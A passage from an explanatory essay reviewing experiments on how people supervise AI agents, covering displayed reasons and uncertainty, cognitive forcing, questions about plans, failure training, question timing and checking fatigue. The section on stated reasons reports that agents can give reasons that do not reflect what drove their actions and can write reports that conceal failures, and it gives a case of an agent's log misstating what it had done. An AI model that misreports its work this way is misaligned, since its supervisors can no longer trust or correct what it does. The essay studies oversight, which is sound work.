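At these rates, operators chose the right plan in about 68% of missions when they saw no reasons, 80% when they saw reasons and 86% when they also saw the uncertainty. Always accepting the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. The reasons helped operators tell good advice from bad, rather than just making them accept more of it. Adding the uncertainty barely changed how often they accepted right recommendations, but it increased how often they rejected wrong ones by 14 percentage points.

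Operators did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload when the display showed more, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had expected. Perhaps the display saved them from having to compare the vehicles on their own. But these operators were not especially busy, since they watched the vehicles and read intelligence messages before each mission, then made one decision.

### Escorting a convoy

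Wright, Chen and colleagues gave people more to do in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017). In their first experiment, 60 people each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city on three missions of about 30 minutes each, while watching camera feeds for threats, reading messages from their commander and answering questions about the situation. RoboLeader, the software assistant from the earlier experiment with four and eight robots, suggested route changes. Six of its 18 suggestions were wrong.

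One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw a reason, such as dense fog on the route. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. The researchers included the age to encourage people to judge the quality of the information, though they predicted that including it would lead to more mistakes.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
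| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Threats spotted | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms about threats | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 59 | 54 | 62 |

Showing people a short reason cut the number of wrong suggestions they accepted by about two-thirds. Adding the age of the report undid most of that gain. Decision times and overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who were shown reasons spotted as many threats as people who weren't.

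The reason probably helped by showing operators what to check. The commander told them by message whether a hazard was real or had cleared. If RoboLeader suggested a detour because of fog, an operator who had read that the fog was gone could reject the suggestion at once. Without a reason, the operator had to work out which hazard the detour was meant to avoid.

It is less clear why the age of the report did harm. An analysis of eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the amount or type of information overwhelmed people. But the age added only a few words, and people who saw it rated themselves, if anything, less rushed and less frustrated than people who saw the reason alone. The main convoy report's explanation, that the age was ambiguous, is more convincing. An operator who reads that a report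 is four hours old doesn't know whether to discount it, and may leave the decision to the agent.

Seeing the age seems to have led some people to defer while helping others, or at least doing them no harm. Six of the 20 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions, compared with nine who saw only the reason and two who saw neither. Half of the 12 people in the experiment who made no mistakes at all had seen the age.

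The group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also trusted the agent least, although the difference in trust was statistically significant only when compared with the group given the most information. A company that chose a display by how much users trusted the agent would therefore have rejected the one that best helped them avoid accepting wrong suggestions.

In a second experiment, operators also received information about hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues found that differences between individuals affected the results more. Showing the age of the report again seemed to make people less careful. Perhaps reasons help less when operators already have most of the information they need to judge the advice.

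### Only up to a point?

The convoy experiment fits the idea that reasons help up to a point and then become too much, but in the experiment with several vehicles, people did best at the highest level of information. At that level, however, operators in one experiment learned what the agent was unsure of, while those in the other learned how old a report was. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't show how much information is too much.

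Other studies also have mixed results. According to Bhaskara, people monitoring a simulated robot understood it best when they saw its reasons and predicted outcomes, and also showing uncertainty had no measurable benefit. People guiding a team of soldiers used more fuel when they saw predictions as well as reasons. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better when an interface showed uncertainty, though this seemed to make it less pleasant to use. Bhaskara concludes that showing an agent's reasons generally improves performance, but that adding further information doesn't reliably improve it more.

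None of these results shows whether reasons help less when people are busier. The experiments compared different displays for people with the same amount of work, and Bhaskara lists the effect of added workload and time pressure as a question for future research. The convoy operators had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they had decided, so they couldn't miss a threat while reading the agent's reason. A developer supervising several agents doesn't get this pause, because the other agents keep working while the developer reads.

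### Reviewing a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent produces a trace, a record of its plan, its actions, its explanations for those actions, and screenshots of the pages it visited.

In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetiser recipes and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the attempts that reached an answer, one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three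 got the right answer.

The participants had the whole trace, but many found it long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the first study. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard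 the tasks were.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the agent's steps, and an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them. Developers make the same mistake when they treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of its work.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

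The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Below the requirements, it listed the agent's assumptions, such as which breed of dog a question referred to. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant words in the trace and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot.

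Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four, with a suggested limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
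| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when they rightly accepted an answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

People made 48 judgements with each interface, so the difference in accuracy comes to two answers. The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. Even the time saved in finding errors is uncertain, because the study was too small to rule out no saving.

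The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was some sign of a mistake. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. A supervisor who uses doubt to decide which agent's work to recheck would lose that signal. People missed only 11 errors with each interface, so this finding also needs a larger study.

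The links may have made people faster but not more accurate because they led straight to the evidence the agent had used. This saves time, but it helps people catch an error only if the error is in that evidence. Many participants checked the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

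Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks also contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the requirements and highlights by hand, but followed the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The researchers also note that participants could use the web freely and that many did the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in everyday use.

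### When a reason is worth reading

The military operators had independent information about the decision, which the people reviewing the web agent lacked. They had read the commander's messages, and the agent's mistakes came from failing to take such information into account. From the agent's reason, they could tell which message to compare it with. Someone checking the price of an aquarium ticket has no such message and has to find the price. This is my best explanation for why reasons improved people's judgement in the military setting but mostly raised their confidence in the web setting, though no experiment has tested it directly.

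A useful reason is short and tells the supervisor what would make the agent wrong, as "dense fog" does for someone who knows the weather. Cutting the text is not enough. The flowchart was shorter than the full trace but hid the details where errors occurred. Adding text can also do harm, since a few extra words about the age of a report misled some convoy operators.

Statements about what the agent doesn't know can help a busy supervisor even more. Operators of several vehicles improved most at rejecting bad plans when they saw such statements, and reviewers of the web agent liked seeing its assumptions and what it had failed to find. But an agent can list only the gaps that it or its designers have recognised. If it mistakes an estimated price for a real one, the supervisor may see a tick beside the price instead of a question mark.

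Finally, checking a reason has to take less time than redoing the task. Convoy operators decided in about eight seconds, but people reviewing the web agent took nearly four minutes per answer, and some repeated the agent's work. If agents run for 12 minutes between stops, the fan-out formula gives 4.1 agents per person with the ordinary trace and 4.3 with the new interface. The new interface would hardly help someone supervising eight agents, unless they used it to check less.

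Checking was also unusually worthwhile in all of these experiments. The agents were wrong between a third and two-thirds of the time, and the convoy operators had trained for an hour and a half. A supervisor whose agent is usually right has less reason to read its explanations.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

In the experiment with several vehicles, the recommendation could be wrong, but Bhaskara notes that the information supporting it was always accurate. Supervisors of today's agents can't rely on that. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions, and write reports that conceal failures. Even a plain log can be wrong. In the pizza task, one participant read that the basket contained three items and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

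A stated reason can be useful even if it isn't the true cause of what the agent did. If an agent says it left refunds out of the billing function because another program subtracts them, the supervisor can check whether that program exists. If it does, the code may be fine. But the supervisor still doesn't know why the agent wrote it that way, or whether it will also leave out refunds in a later task where no other program subtracts them.

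## What gets supervisors to engage again, and at what cost?

An on-screen explanation helps only if the supervisor stops to think about it. Researchers have tried to make supervisors stop by delaying the AI's answer, asking them questions about its plan or letting them experience its failures. They have also tried to make better use of supervisors' attention by having agents ask fewer questions or by giving supervisors something useful to do while an agent runs. Most of these methods take time or effort, which people focused on finishing the task are trying to save.

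### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface design that makes people think before accepting AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 online workers. For each picture of a meal, the workers had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

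A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right for 75% of the meals. Every mistake happened because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could see that one was missing.

Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

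| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than those who had no AI. Their accuracy over all meals did not measurably improve, perhaps because forcing made them less accurate when the AI was right. On those meals, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced people's reliance on correct advice. These interfaces therefore don't help a designer who cares about average accuracy, but they may help a good deal when people are employed to catch the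 AI's mistakes.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. If they work equally well, the button is the obvious choice because it takes only one click, but a larger experiment might find a difference. The extra thinking that forcing produces may be about the meal and not the AI's reasons. When Gajos and Mamykina had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, the participants learned nothing measurable from its explanations.

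Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mainly correlational. People caught more of the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system less and found the task harder. In a direct comparison, however, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not as significantly less likeable or trustworthy, and they did not find the task any harder. Part of the correlation may also arise because catching an AI's mistakes gives people a reason to trust it less.

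The researchers also split participants into halves by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2% to 11% in the higher half. The rise in the lower half, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. Improvements on the ingredient alone were similar, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half, so the higher half's larger benefit was mostly in the harder part of the task, choosing the replacement. The higher half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half did not seem to mind them.

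Participants had no deadline and nothing else to do. Swaroop and colleagues later tested the answer-first design under time pressure, and people still overrelied on the advice less than when they saw it first. Nobody seems to have tested the 30-second wait on people with other work. The fan-out formula gives an estimate of the wait's direct effect on how many agents one person can keep busy. If agents run for 12 minutes between stops, adding 30 seconds to each interaction reduces that number from 4 to 3.7 when interactions take four minutes, and from 13 to 9 when they take one.

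The bigger problem is that a supervisor with seven other agents would probably spend the half-minute wait answering one of them. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to use the wait to form their own idea of the answer, and their participants may well have done so, since they had only a picture of a meal in front of them.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That would reduce the burden on supervisors, but the system would have to identify those cases. An agent with low confidence about refunds could trigger a forced pause, but one that omits refunds with high confidence would not.

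### Questions about the AI's reasons and plans

Another kind of forcing leaves out part of the explanation, so the person has to fill the gap. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with either no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one.

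People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with the full explanation. If people needed a gap in the explanation to make them think, the partial one should have worked best. The result fits better with the maze experiments, where explanations helped when they made a mistake easy to see. As in the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition benefited more.

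Agents often present a plan before they start work, and many developers rely on that plan when they review the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would make people examine it. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the draft. One plan contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

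One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan from a list that included a false option. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. Some people answered both kinds of question, and some answered neither.

People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer questions about assumptions to "what if" questions, but it does not show that either kind is better than asking no questions.

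Even that is uncertain, because a further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the raw figures in two ways. In this analysis, the assumptions group is the least accurate, with odds of a correct judgement less than half those of people with no questions, and the plans with errors appear easier to judge than the sound ones. The analysis may have counted right judgements as wrong ones, since that would reverse both results, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent.

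The questions changed what people looked at. Five of the 12 people interviewed separately had gone straight to the draft, and the questions prompted participants to return to steps and source documents they had skipped. In the main experiment, people typically examined the assumptions of several steps, although they could continue after one. They did not report a significantly higher workload for the tasks than people with no questions. But one interviewee complained that the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process".

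For the billing function, a list of assumptions might include "refunds do not affect the total", which would show the reviewer the fault. But a language model wrote the lists in this experiment, and if it has the same blind spot as the agent, the assumption that matters will be missing. Questions about a plan also cannot reveal errors that the agent makes while carrying out a sound plan. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately excluded such errors.

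### After a failure

People sometimes become more careful without any special interface because they have just seen the AI fail. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Their experiment with planted faults is a small test of how long this lasts.

Each round of the experiment contained one visible failure, one silent defect and one correct piece of work, in an order that varied between participants. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the correct piece of work came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success undid this.

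The 11 cases come from only six people, so one or two unusually careless or unlucky participants could account for much of the gap. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

Their explanation, that the effect of a failure wears off, also doesn't account for a rate as low as 1 in 11. People who had not yet met a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects, so a return to roughly that rate would have meant fixing about four of the 11. People may find a success straight after a failure especially reassuring, but the low rate is at least as likely to be chance. Over the whole experiment, people fixed roughly 40% of silent defects whether the defects came before or after the visible failure, so failures did not make people more careful for long enough to improve the average.

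Organisations can let people experience an agent's failures in training, since nobody can arrange for it to fail visibly just before each silent defect. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues (2008), which used essentially the same simulated life-support system as Manzey's own experiments. Depending on the study, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid, and most of them had not checked it properly. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to skip checks.

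Seeing a system fail seems to help supervisors engage in a way that warnings do not. Many people missed faults despite explicit warnings, both in Manzey and colleagues' experiments and in the one with planted faults. A person who has seen the system fail has reason to think it is wrong more often than they had assumed.

The simulation kept people busy with side tasks, so failure training is one of the few remedies with evidence from people who were multitasking. But it may not help people who open the right readings without taking them in.

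An organisation that uses agents could plant a fault in one job out of twenty and tell supervisors afterwards which faults they had missed. This would give them feedback they don't normally get when a defect goes unnoticed. Somebody would have to write convincing faults and make sure that none reached a customer. Supervisors might also learn to spot planted faults rather than real ones, and the time they spent finding planted faults would be taken from their other work.

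### Asking fewer questions at better times

A supervisor's attention may go further if agents ask for it less often. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mathematically modeled several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it may be able to find in existing records. In one example, a coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

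The model divides time into short periods. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching until the answer arrives. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The objective is to find the way of working that minimizes the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

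Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer and *α* is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after *k* failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p* *α* (1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p* (1 − *α*)^*k*]

If *p* is 60% and *α* is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point, asking the person becomes a better choice than searching again.

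When an agent should ask a question depends on how much other work it has, as well as how unsure it is. An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it does that work. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so scoring each agent's priority separately cannot produce the best order in every case.

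Calculating the best order exactly takes too long for more than a few agents, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible solution and 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks.

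No people took part, and the model assumes that every answer is correct. It therefore treats a person who has thought about a question the same as one who replies just to clear the queue. The objective is to finish the tasks with little delay and effort, so the 18% to 31% measures savings in those and not any improvement in judgement. Fewer interruptions might leave people with more attention for each question, but in Yan's experiment, people who received fewer permission requests blocked fewer of the agent's unrequested actions.

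Still, these questions may demand more thought than permission requests do, because a supervisor can't answer "which time zone?" with "yes". If the agent writing the billing function had asked whether refunds reduce the total, the supervisor would have had to think about refunds, which might have prevented the fault. But the agent can only ask if it realises that it doesn't know, and the model assumes that it does realise this.

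### Staying with the task while the agent works

Supervisors also lose track of an agent because they leave while it is running. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily, and found that both watching the agent and leaving it caused problems during waits of a few minutes. Ten often watched, but they mostly found the agent's running commentary unreadable and felt they were wasting time. Eleven reported switching to another work task and seven to their phones or social media, and they found it hard to resume where they had left off.

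The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built Sidecar, a chat that runs beside the agent's own. It reads what the agent is doing, points out decisions the agent made without being told to, and suggests directions to explore. Users can discuss half-formed ideas with it without changing the agent's work, then send the agent the ones they want to use.

Sixteen people worked with and without Sidecar while prototyping a web application or generating a video. With it, they spent less time away from the task during waits, and felt less scattered and more involved in what the agent was doing. Some noticed decisions that they had failed to specify and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product.

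The extra involvement raised participants' mental workload. They welcomed the effort of thinking about the task, but they also had to work out what Sidecar's suggestions meant and how these related to the agent's work. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were particularly tiring.

The results cover how people behaved and felt, but not whether they caught more of the agent's errors. People may also feel involved simply because they are having a conversation.

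Sidecar has another drawback that a study with one main agent cannot show. Someone who spends each 12-minute run thinking about that run supervises one agent at a time, whereas the developers in Long and colleagues' study filled such waits by starting a second agent. Sidecar may therefore suit work where mistakes have serious consequences better than work where the aim is to keep many agents busy.

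### When more checking wears people out

Instead of using any of these designs, a manager might simply require people to check more, and accountability does seem to increase checking. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said they put extra effort into verifying and justifying AI output because they had to answer for it. One went through results "line by line, I'm accountable for it", and reported that AI had not eased their mental load. Like Shaw and Nave's participants who received a bonus and feedback, these practitioners had a personal reason to care about errors.

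The effort may be hard to sustain. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks with different kinds of AI assistance and without AI. The AI lowered their workload, saved time and made their code more correct. But stress and fatigue grew from task to task, and part of this growth was associated with what the researchers call verification load. They measured it from failures, the time before the code first ran, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities.

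If checking tires people, a rule that demands more of it could make their later checks worse. This is an inference from Fan and colleagues' results, because they did not ask anyone to check more. Their measure also doesn't separate checking from difficulty with the code. Someone whose code keeps failing has a high verification load and good reason to be stressed, even if they aren't checking carefully. Pauses also count towards the load, but in the experiment with planted faults, people who found the defect spent more of their time not typing, so the same pause may be both useful and tiring.

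*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that using an AI assistant to understand existing code increased people's workload, whatever the size of the code or their experience. They still had to read the code, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding. Familiarity with the programming language helped people read code more efficiently without AI, but it did not measurably reduce the extra workload of using AI.

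The two experiments differ in what the AI took over. AI can write code for a programmer, which leaves some effort for checking, but a reviewer trying to understand code has no writing to hand over. As agents write more of the code, more of a developer's job becomes understanding it, so a tool that adds explanations to a review may also add work.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | Deadline or other work? |
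| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button, own answer first or 30-second wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, with no gain in overall accuracy | Up to 30 seconds per decision, and less use of right advice | Neither, though Swaroop and colleagues tested answering first under time pressure |
| Partial explanations (de Jong and colleagues) | Less overreliance than with no explanation, more than with a full one | The person has to fill the gap | Neither reported |
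| Questions about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Less overreliance than with "what if" questions, but no clear gain over no questions | An extra step, with no measurable rise in workload | Neither |
| A visible failure just before (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 12 of 24 silent defects fixed, compared with 1 of 11 after a correct task in between | The failure itself | Neither |
| Experience of failures in training (Manzey and colleagues, on earlier studies) | People were less inclined to skip checks | Training time | Side tasks |
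| Better-timed questions (Wang and colleagues) | 18% to 31% lower cost in simulations | Agents spend time searching | Several agents, but no human participants |
| Side chat during waits (Pu and colleagues) | Less switching away and more sense of involvement | Higher mental workload, and less time for other agents | Neither |

The most important open question is how long these effects last. Sessions with the forcing designs took about 15 minutes for the meal task and an hour for the writing-plan task, and nobody followed the participants for weeks. Some supervisors say they grow less careful with permission requests over time. They could also grow less careful with a quiz about assumptions once they have answered it many times and learned which answer lets the work continue.

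The lack of tests with several agents matters almost as much. A forced pause holds up more work when other agents are waiting, and the supervisor can turn to them instead of reviewing. An experiment would need to give people a queue of agents and count the silent defects they fix across the whole queue, because a design could improve the review of one agent's work by taking time away from the others.
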